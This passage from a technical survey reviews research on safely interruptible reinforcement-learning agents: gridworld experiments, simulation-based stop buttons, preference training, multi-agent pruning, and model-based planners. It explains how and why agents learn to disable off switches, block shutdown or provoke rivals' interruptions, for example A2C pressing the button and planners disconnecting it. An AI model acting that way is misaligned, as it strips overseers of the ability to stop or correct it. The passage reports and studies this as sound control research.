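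The designers want the agent to take the direct route and accept the interruptions. To measure this, they also score each agent with a performance function, which the agent never observes. In the off-switch gridworld, this function is the ordinary reward, counted only in episodes without an interruption. Pressing the button wastes steps in those episodes, so an agent that presses it scores slightly lower than one that doesn't.

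The paper identifies two flaws in this score. An agent that knows in advance whether an interruption is coming could get a perfect score by pressing the button only in the episodes where it would otherwise get stuck, since those don't count against it. Using the score to train an agent could also introduce a bias, which is the problem with discarding interrupted episodes described in the previous section.

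A third weakness is that the score barely reflects whether the agent uses the button, which is the behaviour it is meant to detect. An agent that uses the button loses only a few points for the detour, while an agent that stands still for the whole episode gets −100, although it never touches the button. Evaluators therefore have to look at what an agent does on the board to tell whether it is interruptible.

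The researchers trained two deep reinforcement-learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow. A2C is on-policy, while Rainbow, an extended version of DQN, was off-policy in the form they used. Both had networks with two hidden layers of 100 units and a discount of 0.99. Each algorithm trained for 1 million steps with 20 random seeds, and the researchers removed the worst 25 per cent of runs, mainly because A2C was unstable. A2C learned to press the button, which changed the plotted scores by only 4. Rainbow ignored the interruptions, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicts for Q-learning.

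Because the researchers removed the worst runs, the result shows that A2C can learn to disable its off switch, but not how often it does. If they ranked the runs by reward, they would have tended to remove any in which A2C never discovered the button.

### Two conditions behind Rainbow's result

Rainbow passed only after the researchers made a small change to their program. In the corridor, the agent chooses to move left, but the interruption forces it to move up, which leaves it where it is. The change made Rainbow learn from the executed action, up, instead of the chosen action, left.

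Suppose an agent keeps its action values in a lookup table, and the square beyond the interruption cell is worth 45. When nothing stops the agent, moving left from the interruption cell is worth −1 + 0.99 × 45, or about 44. If the table records executed actions, this value stays at about 44, because the forced steps change only the entry for moving up.

Now suppose the table records chosen actions. A stuck agent keeps choosing left for the rest of the episode, perhaps 95 times, without moving. In an episode without an interruption, it chooses left there once and moves on. In the log, left therefore works only about one time in a hundred, and the value of choosing left falls to about −28. The agent will now prefer the button, even though its Q-learning rule hasn't changed.

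The second condition was that Rainbow learned from one reward at a time. Rainbow's targets normally add up several rewards, but the researchers used only one because longer targets make the algorithm partly on-policy. They report that with three-step targets, Rainbow quickly changed its behaviour in another gridworld, described below.

They don't report a three-step result for the off-switch gridworld, and the agent might not have pressed the button. When an n-step target starts with the move onto the interruption cell, an interruption adds n − 1 forced steps to it. The agent loses 1 point per step and is interrupted half the time, so the average loss is (n − 1)/2, ignoring discounting. With three-step targets this is 1 point, less than the 4 points the agent would lose on a 4-step detour. With ten-step targets it would be 4.5 points, enough to make the detour worthwhile. A method with moderately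 long targets could therefore pass this test but fail on a board where the button was closer.

### The whisky that impairs the agent

The whisky-and-gold gridworld tests whether an agent avoids damaging itself. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a gold coin, which ends the episode. On the way, it can drink a flask of whisky for an extra 5, but it then acts at random 90 per cent of the time and takes much longer to reach the gold. The designers want the agent to walk around the flask.

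Rainbow drank the whisky because its Q-learning update estimates how well the agent could do if it followed the best policy, which after drinking is still to walk straight to the gold. The estimate ignores that the whisky raises the agent's exploration rate, so it can no longer walk straight. When the researchers replaced the Q-learning update with Sarsa's, Rainbow learned to avoid the whisky. They didn't test A2C in this environment because it has no exploration rate for the whisky to raise.

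Langlois and Everitt ran tabular Q-learning, ordinary Sarsa (Empirical Sarsa), Safe Sarsa (Virtual Sarsa) and an evolution strategy on modified versions of the two gridworlds. They recorded whether the trained agent was more likely to move towards or away from the button or flask when it first had the choice.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
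| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy (UH-CMA-ES) | Yes | No |

None of the four algorithms does what the designers want in both gridworlds. In both, something replaces the agent's chosen action, and an algorithm either takes such replacements into account or ignores them, so the algorithms that leave the off switch alone also ignore the effects of the whisky.

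Q-learning can pass both tests if the log records the executed action for the off switch and the chosen action for the whisky. The designers must therefore know in advance which changes to its actions the agent should accept and which it should avoid. This is easy with one button and one flask, but a real robot might slow down because an operator has limited its speed or because a motor is wearing out.

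Langlois and Everitt changed both boards to make them easier to analyse. In the original off-switch gridworld, whether the agent can leave the interruption cell depends on whether it has already been stopped there. They added a square below the cell. The first interruption moves the agent into that square, where it always stays, so the interruption depends only on the agent's position. They also shrank the whisky board to four squares by two. Random steps do less harm on a small board, so they biased the steps away from the gold. After drinking the whisky, an agent that tries to move right succeeds only 19 per cent of the time and moves left 36 per cent.

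Langlois and Everitt's results agree with the theory, but their paper describes the experiments inconsistently. They report 100 million training steps and 15 runs per algorithm in the main text, but 10 million steps and 10 runs in the appendix. They also report in the appendix that all final policies of the same algorithm behaved alike, yet some Virtual Sarsa runs kept switching strategies in the off-switch gridworld, probably because of the fixed learning rate. They used a fixed rate of 0.1 there because, with a shrinking one, the algorithms were extremely slow to learn how much a permanent interruption reduces total reward.

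An agent can pass this test simply because it never found out what the button does. That is unlikely to explain Q-learning's indifference to the button, because Empirical Sarsa explored the same board in the same way and learned to press it.

### Continuing the episode in simulation

Another approach prevents the agent from noticing the interruption. In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) propose a stop button that switches the agent's inputs from its real sensors to a simulation of the same task. The agent then controls a simulated body and keeps collecting simulated reward. Meanwhile, the real machine halts, and an operator can steer it to safety by remote control.

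If the operator has moved the machine, the agent is far from its work when the simulation ends, and it loses reward on the way back. It could learn to avoid this loss by disabling the button. Riedl and Harrison therefore make a temporary copy of the agent. The copy steers the real machine back without learning, while the original keeps working and learning in the simulation. The original takes over again when the machine reaches a state that gives the highest reward the agent has ever received.

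One experiment used tabular Q-learning on a small board. The agent earned 10 points for each step in a work cell and −1 for each step elsewhere. A simulated person walked around the board and sometimes pressed a button, after which remote control moved the agent away from its work. The agent could go to the button and disable it. Training lasted 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps each. Each step away from work earned 11 points less than a step in a work cell, so the number of such steps in the agent's log can be calculated from the total reward.

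| Condition | Total reward | Steps away from work in the log | Disables the button? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | 3 | No |
| Interruptions only after training | 5,655 | 395 | No |
| Interruptions during training | 9,945 | 5 | Yes |
| Simulation with gradual return | 9,967 | 3 | No |
| Simulation with immediate return | 9,758 | 22 | No |

Disabling the button took the agent away from work for only two extra steps, while 50 interruptions in a trial kept it away for almost 400. With the simulation and the gradual return, the agent's log looked as if nobody had interrupted it. However, the 9,967 points are partly simulated. The real machine spent 263 steps away from its work, so its real reward would have been about 7,100.

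In the third row, a Q-learning agent learned to disable the button, which seems to contradict the theorem that Q-learning is safely interruptible. The most likely explanation is that the log recorded the remote control as part of the environment. If the agent chose to stay in the work cell but ended up somewhere else, Q-learning would attribute the lost reward to staying, just as it would if the log recorded the agent's chosen actions in the off-switch corridor.

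The last row is also less reassuring than it looks, because the result changed when Riedl and Harrison moved the button by one cell and set the reward outside the work cell to 0. The version with immediate return then disabled the button every time, while the full method still left it alone. If they had tested only the original layout, they could have concluded that the gradual return was unnecessary.

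Riedl and Harrison's method has an advantage over giving the agent extra reward during an interruption. That reward has to be the right amount and apply to the right states, which they consider hard to calculate. A simulation supplies it automatically, but only if it models the task accurately. If the task is harder in the simulation than in reality, the agent may learn to avoid the button, and if the task is easier, the agent may learn to seek the button. Riedl and Harrison have no proof that their method always works. They also assume that the agent can't inspect or change the code that redirects its sensors, and that it already knows how to get back to work. A gridworld can be copied exactly, so their experiment doesn't test the hardest requirement, which is building an accurate simulation. A designer with an equally accurate simulator of a warehouse could do much of the training in the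 simulator, where nobody would need to interrupt the agent for safety.

### Training from a supervisor's preferences

An agent that learns from people's judgements could learn directly to leave the button alone. In *PARENTING*, Frye and Feige (2019) trained an agent this way on the off-switch gridworld. In unfamiliar surroundings, the agent proposes two actions and waits for a supervisor to choose between them. It also records some of its behaviour and later asks the supervisor to compare pairs of clips. A neural network learns to predict which action the supervisor would prefer, and the agent acts on these predictions.

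Before this training, the agent had learned to find goals in ordinary mazes. After 50 questions on the off-switch board, Frye and Feige checked whether its preferred route included the button. They repeated the procedure 100 times, and the route never included it. Even if one accepts the set-up, 100 trials without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent.

The supervisor was a program that gave perfect answers, based on a safe policy that Frye and Feige assumed a person would have in mind. They argue that a supervisor would never favour a clip in which the agent avoids interruption. This may be true of someone who knows what the button does, but then the experiment mainly shows that the agent can copy a correct preference from a few examples. Someone who didn't recognise the button might prefer clips in which the agent reaches its goal, and half of the clips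 without a button press would end with the agent stuck.

Longer clips may increase the risk. In the off-switch test, each clip showed a single action. Frye and Feige's full method gradually moves to longer clips so that the supervisor can see an action's later benefits and the agent can outperform its supervisor. In the off-switch gridworld, a longer clip could show that pressing the button leads to the goal every time. Frye and Feige tested longer clips only in a plant-watering task with no off switch.

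In the off-switch task, Frye and Feige also tested the agent on the same board where it had received feedback. *AI Safety Gridworlds* suggests that feedback could teach an agent to leave all interruption mechanisms alone, but specifies that the agent should get none in the gridworld used for evaluation. Otherwise, it may learn only to avoid one particular square. Frye and Feige did test their method on new boards in a different task, moving a box without trapping it in a corner. Training on 20 or 40 other boards reduced the number of questions the agent needed on the new ones. A similar test with different kinds of off switch would be more informative than further trials on the same board.

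### Rewarding indifference to episode length

Cullen and colleagues (2026) train agents to have no preference about how long an episode lasts. An agent that prefers longer episodes has an incentive to resist being switched off, and their method is meant to remove that incentive. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes their experiments and criticises the approach.

In their gridworlds, the agent collects coins and can step on a button to make the episode longer. Two measures assess its behaviour. Neutrality is highest when the agent is equally likely to bring about each possible episode length:

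Neutrality = −Σ p(l) log₂ p(l),

where p(l) is the probability of an episode of length l. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time has a neutrality of 1, and an agent that always chooses the same one has a neutrality of 0. Usefulness compares the coins the agent collects with the most it could have collected in an episode of the same length, and averages this ratio over the lengths it brings about.

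The DReST training method gives the agent less reward if it keeps choosing the same episode length. Cullen and colleagues report that agents trained with DReST achieved nearly the best possible neutrality and usefulness, and they consider the method a promising way to remove resistance to shutdown.

The main objection is that an agent can have perfect usefulness and still collect few coins. Suppose it can collect 1 coin in a short episode and 2 in a long one. A neutral agent that plays both perfectly collects 1.5 on average, while an ordinary agent always presses the button and collects 2. If the long episode offers 100 coins, the neutral agent still chooses the short one half the time, so it averages 50.5 instead of 100. The loss has no upper limit, because a designer can always add more coins to the long episode. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* compares the neutral agent to someone who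 reasons that they'll be better off not paying their taxes whether or not they end up in jail, and ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. According to the paper, Cullen and colleagues know that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning of the word.

This objection is strongest when the agent has a legitimate reason to make the episode longer, for instance when a robot recharges its battery to finish a job. If the button blocks a shutdown that people want, the training is meant to make the agent forgo the extra coins. A safely interruptible agent in the off-switch gridworld also gives up a large reward by leaving the button alone. The method does not distinguish between recharging a battery and blocking a shutdown, so the neutral agent recharges its battery only half the time.

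A second problem is that the neutral agent also presses the button half the time, while the designers of the off-switch gridworld want an agent that never presses it. Cullen and colleagues test for a different property, that the agent has no preference about when it stops, so success by their measures doesn't show that an agent will leave its off switch alone.

### The inconclusive cart-pole runs

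In the cart-pole task, a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. A version in OpenAI Gym interrupts the agent whenever the cart moves more than 1 unit to the right of the centre. An agent that learns to avoid interruptions should spend more time on the left.

In *(Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-Learning*, Möhn compared agents trained with and without these interruptions. Sarsa(λ) is a version of Sarsa that spreads each update over earlier steps. For each condition, Möhn trained 156 agents from scratch, each for 200 episodes of up to 500 steps. He at first concluded that interruptions made Sarsa(λ) spend four to six times as many steps on the left, and Q-learning two to three times as many.

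Möhn has since marked this notebook as outdated because its conclusions did not hold up after corrections. Stuart Armstrong and Patrick LaVictoire had pointed out flaws in his method, and the results also varied widely between runs. He measured the tendency to one side as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of time on the right to time on the left, so −2 means four times as long on the left. For Sarsa(λ), interruptions moved this figure strongly to the left in one run, from 0.56 to −2.05, and to the right in another, from −1.25 to 0.26.

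In a revised notebook, Möhn used ten times as much data and made the comparison fairer. An interrupted cart never spends time beyond the 1-unit mark, so he also ignored everything that uninterrupted carts did after crossing it. The cart's average position, in units from the centre, was then as follows:

| Algorithm | Without interruptions | With interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Sarsa(λ) | −0.06 | −0.12 |
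| Q-learning | −0.07 | −0.16 |

Both averages moved to the left, but only slightly compared with the standard deviation of the positions, which was between 0.37 and 0.49. Möhn drew no firm conclusion and instead listed questions, such as why the distributions took so long to settle and whether his baseline was fair.

Q-learning moved at least as far as Sarsa(λ), but this doesn't contradict the theory. The interruptions in this task end the episode, and Q-learning also learns to avoid them if its learning rule treats them as terminations. The theorems wouldn't cover Möhn's agents in any case, because the agents estimated values with an approximation instead of a lookup table.

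Even a clear shift to the left would have been hard to interpret. A cart may stay on the left because it has learned to avoid interruptions, or because its few long training episodes happened to take place there. The off-switch gridworld avoids this ambiguity by giving the agent a button whose only use is to avoid interruptions. Möhn's ideas for further work include adding such a feature to the cart-pole task. Another, suggested by Joel Lehman, is to train a second agent to interrupt the first and reward it for making the first behave badly. The second agent would search for interruption patterns that cause bad behavior, whereas each test so far has used a single pattern that the designer chose in advance.

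## Interruptions among several learning agents

When several agents learn side by side, one can learn from another's interruptions. El Mhamdi and colleagues illustrate this with two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking. Adam sits in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars earn reward for travelling fast and lose some for driving too close to the vehicle ahead. Adam often takes over and brakes, but not when Bob's car is right behind him, because he fears a collision. Bob never intervenes. Adam's braking slows both cars, so Bob's car learns to follow closely and accept the small penalty. Adam can still brake, but he is now afraid to, even when there is snow on the road and he wants to slow down.

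Suppose Bob's car earns 1 for each stretch of road at full speed and 0.4 if Adam brakes, and loses 0.2 for following too closely. If Adam brakes on half of the stretches where he has room to, keeping a distance earns 0.7 on average and following closely earns 0.8. If Adam never braked, keeping a distance would earn 1.

Making each car's learning rule safely interruptible on its own doesn't solve this. Q-learning ignores overrides of an agent's own actions, but nobody overrides Bob's car. It executes every action it chooses, and Adam's braking appears in its log as part of the environment. The single-agent theorems assume that the environment stays the same however often people interrupt. The environment of Bob's car includes Adam's car, so it changes with how often Adam brakes.

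Adam could also maliciously time his braking to teach Bob's car to drive dangerously. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore want agents to learn properly under any pattern of interruptions, including the worst an operator could choose.

### A definition without an optimal policy

The single-agent definition compares the agent's policy with the optimal one. Among several learning agents, the best policy for each depends on what the others do, which keeps changing as they learn. A Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies in which no agent gains by changing only its own, is a poor alternative standard because learning algorithms often have no guarantee of reaching one, even in simple games. It makes little sense to require interrupted agents to reach an equilibrium that uninterrupted agents might miss.

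*Dynamic safe interruptibility* is therefore about single learning steps instead of the end result. A group of m agents has this property if two conditions hold for every initiation function and every interruption policy:

- **Infinite exploration.** There is a sequence θₜ tending to 1 under which the agents still try every action in every state infinitely often.
- **Independent updates.** Given the current value tables of all the agents, the state and the action, the probabilities for each agent's next table don't depend on θ.

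For agent i with table Q⁽ⁱ⁾, the condition on updates is

P(Q⁽ⁱ⁾ₜ₊₁ | Q⁽¹⁾ₜ, …, Q⁽ᵐ⁾ₜ, sₜ, aₜ, θ) = P(Q⁽ⁱ⁾ₜ₊₁ | Q⁽¹⁾ₜ, …, Q⁽ᵐ⁾ₜ, sₜ, aₜ).

Interruptions may change which steps the agents experience, but not what an agent learns from a given step. The tables therefore can't settle on values that would have been impossible without interruptions. The definition does allow interruptions to make one possible outcome more likely than another. For example, two robots that meet in a corridor could settle on both keeping left or both keeping right. If people often steer them to the left, they will probably settle on the left.

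Neither the 2016 definition nor the dynamic definition from El Mhamdi and colleagues implies the other, even for a single agent. An agent that explores forever but never changes its table satisfies the dynamic definition, because θ has no effect on a table that stays the same. But it fails the 2016 definition because it learns nothing. An agent that follows the optimal policy from the start satisfies the 2016 definition but fails the dynamic one because it never explores. Dynamic safe interruptibility keeps interruptions from distorting learning, but it doesn't ensure that the agent learns good behaviour.

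El Mhamdi and colleagues define a *neutral* learning rule to find algorithms with this property. The update formula of a neutral rule doesn't contain θ. The data the rule uses at each step also don't depend on θ, given the state, the agents' tables and the joint action (the combination of actions all the agents execute). Q-learning and Safe Sarsa are neutral, but ordinary Sarsa isn't, because its data include the next executed action, which an interruption may have imposed.

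### Agents that observe every action

A joint action learner keeps a separate value for every joint action in every state. Theorem 2 in the paper shows that joint action learners with a neutral rule and enough exploration are dynamically safely interruptible. Once the state and the joint action are fixed, the reward and the next state depend only on the environment, not on whether an agent chose its action or was forced to take it. Bob's car would have a value of 1 for keeping its distance while Adam's car drives on, and a value of 0.4 for keeping its distance while Adam's car brakes. If Adam braked more often, Bob's car would update the second value more often, but neither value would change.

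Each joint action learner has to observe what all the other agents do, and its table of values grows exponentially with the number of agents. With ten cars and five actions each, it needs almost 10 million entries for each state, while a car that tracked only its own actions would need five.

Correct values also aren't enough for Bob's car to choose an action, because it controls only its own part of the joint action. If it assumes that Adam's car will play its part in the best combination, it keeps its distance. But if it predicts what Adam's car will do from past behaviour, it expects braking half the time, so it again compares 0.7 with 0.8 and follows closely. The value tables would then satisfy the definition, but Adam still couldn't brake. El Mhamdi and colleagues recognise this gap. They suggest requiring everything the policy depends on to be independent of θ, which would include such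 predictions, but they don't develop a method that achieves this.

### Agents that observe only their own actions

An independent learner keeps values only for its own actions and treats the other agents as part of the environment. This takes much less computation and often works in practice, but it is not guaranteed to work. Independent Q-learners are not dynamically safely interruptible (Theorem 3).

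The proof uses a game in which agents A and B each play 0 or 1. Both get a reward of 1 if they play the same number and 0 if they don't. There is only one state, and future rewards don't count. Interruptions force A to play 0 and B to play 1. People signal an interruption to both agents at every step, and each agent obeys with probability θ.

Suppose B's table currently favours 1, and A plays 0. A earns the reward only if B also plays 0. For this to happen, B has to ignore the signal, explore and happen to pick 0, which has probability

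(1 − θ) × ε × ½ = ε(1 − θ)/2.

With ε = 0.1, this chance falls from 0.05 to 0.005 as θ rises from 0 to 0.9. The state, the tables and A's action are the same at both values of θ, but A learns something different, which violates the condition on updates.

These probabilities are small, but the agents can end up with badly mismatched policies. If θ stays at 0.9, A plays 0 and B plays 1 at least 90 per cent of the time. Each agent adapts to the other's overrides, so A learns to prefer 1 and B learns to prefer 0. If the interruptions then stopped and ε were still 0.1, the two would match in only 9.5 per cent of steps until they had relearned the game, compared with 90.5 per cent for agents that had settled on the same number.

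### Dropping the interrupted steps

El Mhamdi and colleagues fix the problem with independent learners by adding a signal. After every step, each agent is told whether any agent was interrupted, and if so, all of them leave that step out of their learning. They call this pruning. They prove in Theorem 4 that independent learners with pruning, a neutral rule and enough exploration are dynamically safely interruptible.

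In the matching game, A now learns only from steps in which B followed its base policy. The chance that playing 0 earns the reward is then 0.05 for any θ, the same as without interruptions. Bob's car would not learn from the stretches where Adam braked, so it would value keeping its distance at 1 and following closely at 0.8.

Discarding whole interrupted episodes biases the data, as an earlier section showed, but pruning single interrupted steps does not in this model, because it removes them at random. Chance determines whether an agent obeys the signal before the agents choose their actions and the environment responds. The interruption is therefore independent of what B would have chosen, given the state, and of what happened next, given the joint action.

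The result is different if interruptions depend on the outcome of the step. Suppose that a turning leads to a clear road 70 per cent of the time and to a traffic jam 30 per cent, and that the log marks four out of five steps ending in a jam as interrupted. Removing the interrupted steps from every 100 leaves 70 clear roads and 6 jams, so the car estimates the chance of a jam at 8 per cent. If the log marked every step ending in a jam, the jam would seem unreachable. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn about this extreme case.

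Pruning is also biased if the supervisor reacts to what an agent is about to do. If someone overrides B whenever it is about to play 0, the remaining steps never show B playing 0, and A's chance of a reward falls from 0.05 to 0. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the signal depends only on what people observe before the agents choose. This assumption is likely to fail in practice, because people often step in when they see that a car is about to do something dangerous.

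Even unbiased pruning can discard most of the data. In the matching game with θ at 0.9, only 1 per cent of steps remain. If each of 100 cars is independently interrupted 1 per cent of the time, 37 per cent of steps remain. One reviewer thought the method "overly strong". Another pointed out that cars of different brands may not exchange the signal. A practical version might discard a step only when the interruption affected a nearby car, but the proof doesn't cover that version.

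### An error in one of the exploration schedules

Both positive results depend on infinite exploration. Theorem 1 gives two schedules for ε and θ that are meant to guarantee it, even if people try to interrupt every agent at every step. In the May 2017 preprint by El Mhamdi and colleagues, the schedule based on the number n of visits to the current state is

ε = c / n^(1/m) and θ = 1 − c′ / n^(1/m),

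where m is again the number of agents. For a single agent, ε and 1 − θ would both fall as 1/n, faster than the 1/√n in Orseau and Armstrong's schedule.

The proof concerns steps at which all the agents explore and all ignore the signal. The chance that all explore is εᵐ = cᵐ/n, and the chance that all ignore the signal is (1 − θ)ᵐ = c′ᵐ/n. The product of these chances falls as 1/n², so the agents may stop trying some joint actions. The rate given in the proof is 1/n, which would be slow enough to prevent this.

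Suppose two agents each have two actions, both wrongly prefer the action that the interruption imposes, and c = c′ = 1. However long they run, they will both try the other action at the same step only 0.4 times on average.

Replacing 1/m with 1/(2m) in both formulas corrects the error. The product then falls as 1/n, and with one agent the schedule is the same as Orseau and Armstrong's. But the agents become obedient very slowly. With ten agents and c′ = 1, each would still ignore 63 per cent of signals after 10,000 visits to a state, and 50 per cent after a million.

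The other schedule, ε = c/log t and θ = 1 − c′/log t, doesn't have this problem. Any power of log t grows more slowly than t, so the agents keep exploring no matter how many there are. The later theorems need only one schedule that works, so they still hold.

El Mhamdi and colleagues expect that faster schedules would be good enough in practice, since people rarely try to interrupt every agent all the time. A reviewer asked for experiments to show how much faster, but the paper contains only theory. On a real road, trying every joint action would include braking hard with another car close behind, so designers would have to do this exploration in a simulator.

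### Provoking a rival's interruption

Bob's car gains by preventing an interruption of another car, but an agent can also gain by causing one. The essay *Indifference* shows this by adapting the example to two racing cars that train on a cold track for a race in the tropics. When a car skids on ice, its controllers brake it remotely and compensate it for the lost reward, so that it doesn't learn to avoid ice that won't be there on race day. The compensation makes each car indifferent to being braked. But each car still learns to force the other onto the ice, because it is likely to win when the other is braked.

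The essay's solution is to compensate every car for every interruption, including those of its rivals. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss is worth 0 and the cars are evenly matched, so each expects 0.5. If one car forces the other onto the ice and is then certain to win, its expected reward rises to 1, and it receives a correction of −0.5. The braked car's expected reward falls to 0, and it receives +0.5. Both totals stay at 0.5, so neither car gains by causing or preventing an interruption.

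To calculate these corrections, the designers have to know each car's expected reward with and without the interruption, which depends on how all the other cars would respond. One commenter objected that an agent joining later could upset the balance. Pruning requires much less information, since the agents only need a signal that an interruption took place.

### An adversary who disturbs perception

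The malicious operator in the two-car example can choose when to interrupt, but the cars still observe the true state of the road. *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2018) adds an adversary who creates dangerous situations, for example by falsifying what the agent observes. The paper shows that designers then face a trade-off between the probability that the agent follows the optimal policy in the limit and the probability that it escapes from a dangerous situation.

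In a master's thesis with the same title, Åslund (2018) explains the trade-off using a small example with two important states, y and z. People can interrupt the agent only in y. The agent has learned to take action a in y, which leads to z, and then action b in z, which gives a reward of 16 and leads back to y. Taking a in z gives a reward of −30 and leaves the agent in z. When the adversary makes z look like y, the agent keeps taking a in z. If it has stopped exploring, it stays there, where nobody can interrupt it. If it still acts at random 5 per cent of the time, it takes b by chance about once in 40 steps and returns to y, after losing about 1,170 on average.

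An agent still learning at a reasonable rate would soon lower its estimate for a and escape the trap by itself. The trap is therefore most dangerous for an agent whose learning rate has shrunk almost to zero, as the convergence proofs require.

Åslund's remedy is to let exploration fall only to a fixed level above zero. He gives the example of a self-driving car that relies on radio traffic reports. An adversary could report false traffic jams on all the main roads to lure the car onto a forest track and ambush it. A car that sometimes picks a different route is harder to ambush, but it takes the fastest route less often. Random actions are also a drawback in the small example, where an agent that acts at random more than roughly 7 per cent of the time does better to avoid z altogether, because it would take the harmful action there too often.

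The car's random actions shouldn't include driving off the road. This rules out ε-greedy exploration, which gives every action some chance of being chosen. Åslund prefers strategies based on how the agent ranks its actions, which can give the worst ones no chance. The agent should still become certain to obey interruptions, on the assumption that too many interruptions are better than too few. Such an agent can't in general satisfy the 2016 definition, because its permanent randomness keeps it from matching the optimal policy. Åslund instead compares it with the best policy that has the required amount of randomness.

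The adversary can also target the operator. Åslund suggests that someone could change the car's music to songs that encourage speeding, making the passenger less willing to brake. Like Adam, the passenger would still have a working brake but wouldn't use it.

### Neural networks and stored experience

El Mhamdi and colleagues prove their results for lookup tables and leave neural networks as an open question. They expect that a network may overfit the states that interruptions push the agents into, fitting those states closely at the expense of others. They suggest using experience replay, in which an agent stores past steps and trains on samples from this memory. They think that sampling more often from steps taken long after the last interruption would probably solve the problem.

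This would give the network a more balanced set of states, but it could leave too few examples from the places where people interrupt most. If Adam always brakes before icy bends, Bob's car would rarely train on them, although it needs to drive well there if Adam ever stops intervening.

Stored steps also go out of date when several agents are learning, because an independent learner's memory reflects how the other agents behaved at the time. Pruning removes the steps in which those agents were overridden, but not the steps in which they followed their old policies. If Adam's car has since learned to slow down before bends by itself, Bob's car would still be training on steps in which Adam's car didn't slow down.

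## Agents that plan with a model of the world

The agents described so far learn which actions or policies lead to high return. A model-based agent instead learns to predict the results of its actions and uses those predictions to plan. It logs the state, action, reward and next state at each step, and from this log it learns a model that predicts the reward and next state for any state and action. Before it acts, it tries out many courses of action in the model and picks the one with the highest expected return. It then takes the first step and plans again from the state it reaches.

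Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, distinguishes the learning world, where such an agent acts and fills its log, from the planning world, the model where it tries out plans. People interrupt the agent in the learning world, but it plans around interruptions only if the planning world contains them too, which depends largely on what the log records.

### What the log records

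In the two-state example, the safe action (reward 0.9) keeps the agent in the first state, and the risky action (reward 1) takes it to the second. There, the agent works for a reward of 1 unless an interruption makes it idle for a reward of 0. Suppose someone presses the button on every visit to the second state, the agent obeys half the time (θ = 0.5), and the discount is again 0.5. Suppose also that the agent can disconnect the button for good by spending one step in the first state. That step earns 0.85.

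If the log records executed actions, the model learns that working earns 1 and idling earns 0, no matter how often people press the button. The agent then plans as if it will be able to work when it reaches the second state. If the log records chosen actions, the model learns that choosing to work earns only 0.5 on average.

| The model learns from | Risky action | Safe action | Disconnecting | Plan |
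|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executed actions | 2 | 1.9 | 1.85 | Risky action |
| Chosen actions | 1.71 | 1.83 | 1.85 | Disconnect the button |

Disconnecting the button leads to the same future in both models, but it is the best plan only in the second, where the interruptions make the alternatives worse.

A planner needs much less experience than a value-based agent to learn to disconnect the button that interrupts it. Q-learning with a badly kept log has to disconnect the button many times before the estimated value of doing so exceeds that of the other actions. A planner can observe once that disconnecting the button stops the interruptions and once that interruptions reduce reward, then disconnect the button at the next opportunity.

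Showing the planner the stop signal does no harm if the planner has a model of executed actions. It may predict every press of the button correctly, but a press doesn't change what it expects to be able to do. With a model of chosen actions, the signal makes matters worse, because the planner can learn when people are likely to be at the button and enter the second state only when they aren't.

Interruptions can also bias planning through predictions of the agent's own behaviour. In the log of executed actions, the agent idles on half of its visits to the second state. A planner that used this log to predict its later actions, instead of assuming that it would carry out its plan, would again undervalue the risky action. Holtman notes that one could train a second model to predict the agent's actions, which would give the agent a sort of self-knowledge, but never uses one in a planning world.

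Langlois and Everitt's proof about Q-learning's objective also covers value iteration, a planning method that uses a known model to apply the same update to every entry of a table. If the model leaves out the overrides, the plan does not account for them. By contrast, a planner that tests whole policies in a simulator with a simulated supervisor maximises the reward it gets under supervision. Designers who add realistic supervisors to a simulator may therefore give the planner an incentive to avoid the real ones.

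Limiting a planner to a few steps ahead gives only weak protection. Holtman describes a planner with a short horizon, which can't make any long-term plans. In the two-state example without the option to disconnect the button, a planner that looks one step ahead takes the risky action, because it earns 1 instead of 0.9. A planner that looks two steps ahead with a model of chosen actions plays safe first, because taking the risky action now earns 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, while playing safe now and taking the risk next time earns 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.4. Since it plans afresh at every step, it postpones the risk forever.

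### Ignorant and realistic planners

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study a closely related choice. Their agents can rewrite their own policy or goals, and the question is which policy the agent assumes will choose its later actions. If π is the current policy and π′ the policy after the change, the two ways to value an action are

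ignorant: E[u + γV(h′, π)]

realistic: E[u + γV(h′, π′)]

where u is the next step's reward according to the agent's current goal and h′ is the history after that step. An ignorant planner evaluates the future as if its current policy would stay in control, so it is indifferent to changes. A realistic planner foresees what its changed self would do, and avoids changes that would make it worse at its current goal.

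An interruption is a temporary change of policy, so a planner with a model of executed actions is ignorant in this sense. The comparison isn't exact, because the theorems cover only changes the agent makes to itself. But Everitt and colleagues add that a realistic agent would also resist its designers if they tried to correct a badly specified goal.

Everitt and colleagues nevertheless prefer realistic agents, because an ignorant agent takes no care to protect itself. Their example is a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer. An ignorant rover would not count this as a loss, because it plans as if its old policy will keep driving. They conclude that an agent with any chance of modifying itself must be able to predict the consequences of doing so.

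A designer who wants a planner to accept its stop button but protect its computer from damage therefore has to treat interruption and damage differently. The whisky and off-switch gridworlds posed the same problem for value-based agents. It is somewhat easier to solve in a planner, because the designer can include damage in the model and leave out the stop button.

### A universal agent that is safely interruptible

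Orseau and Armstrong also ask whether an agent that can learn almost any world can be safely interruptible. AIXI, an idealised planner and an obvious candidate, can fail the test even if nobody interrupts it. It starts with a prior probability for every computable environment, updates these probabilities as it observes more, and chooses the plan with the highest expected reward. It is optimal only relative to its prior, and unless it explores more than maximising expected reward requires, it may never discover that another policy is better.

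"Safely Interruptible Agents" instead considers an agent that Lattimore and Hutter designed in 2011. The agent has a fixed list of all computable deterministic environments. It rules out every environment that its observations have contradicted and follows the best policy for the first one left. Occasionally, at time t, it acts at random for about log t steps to test the environment it currently assumes.

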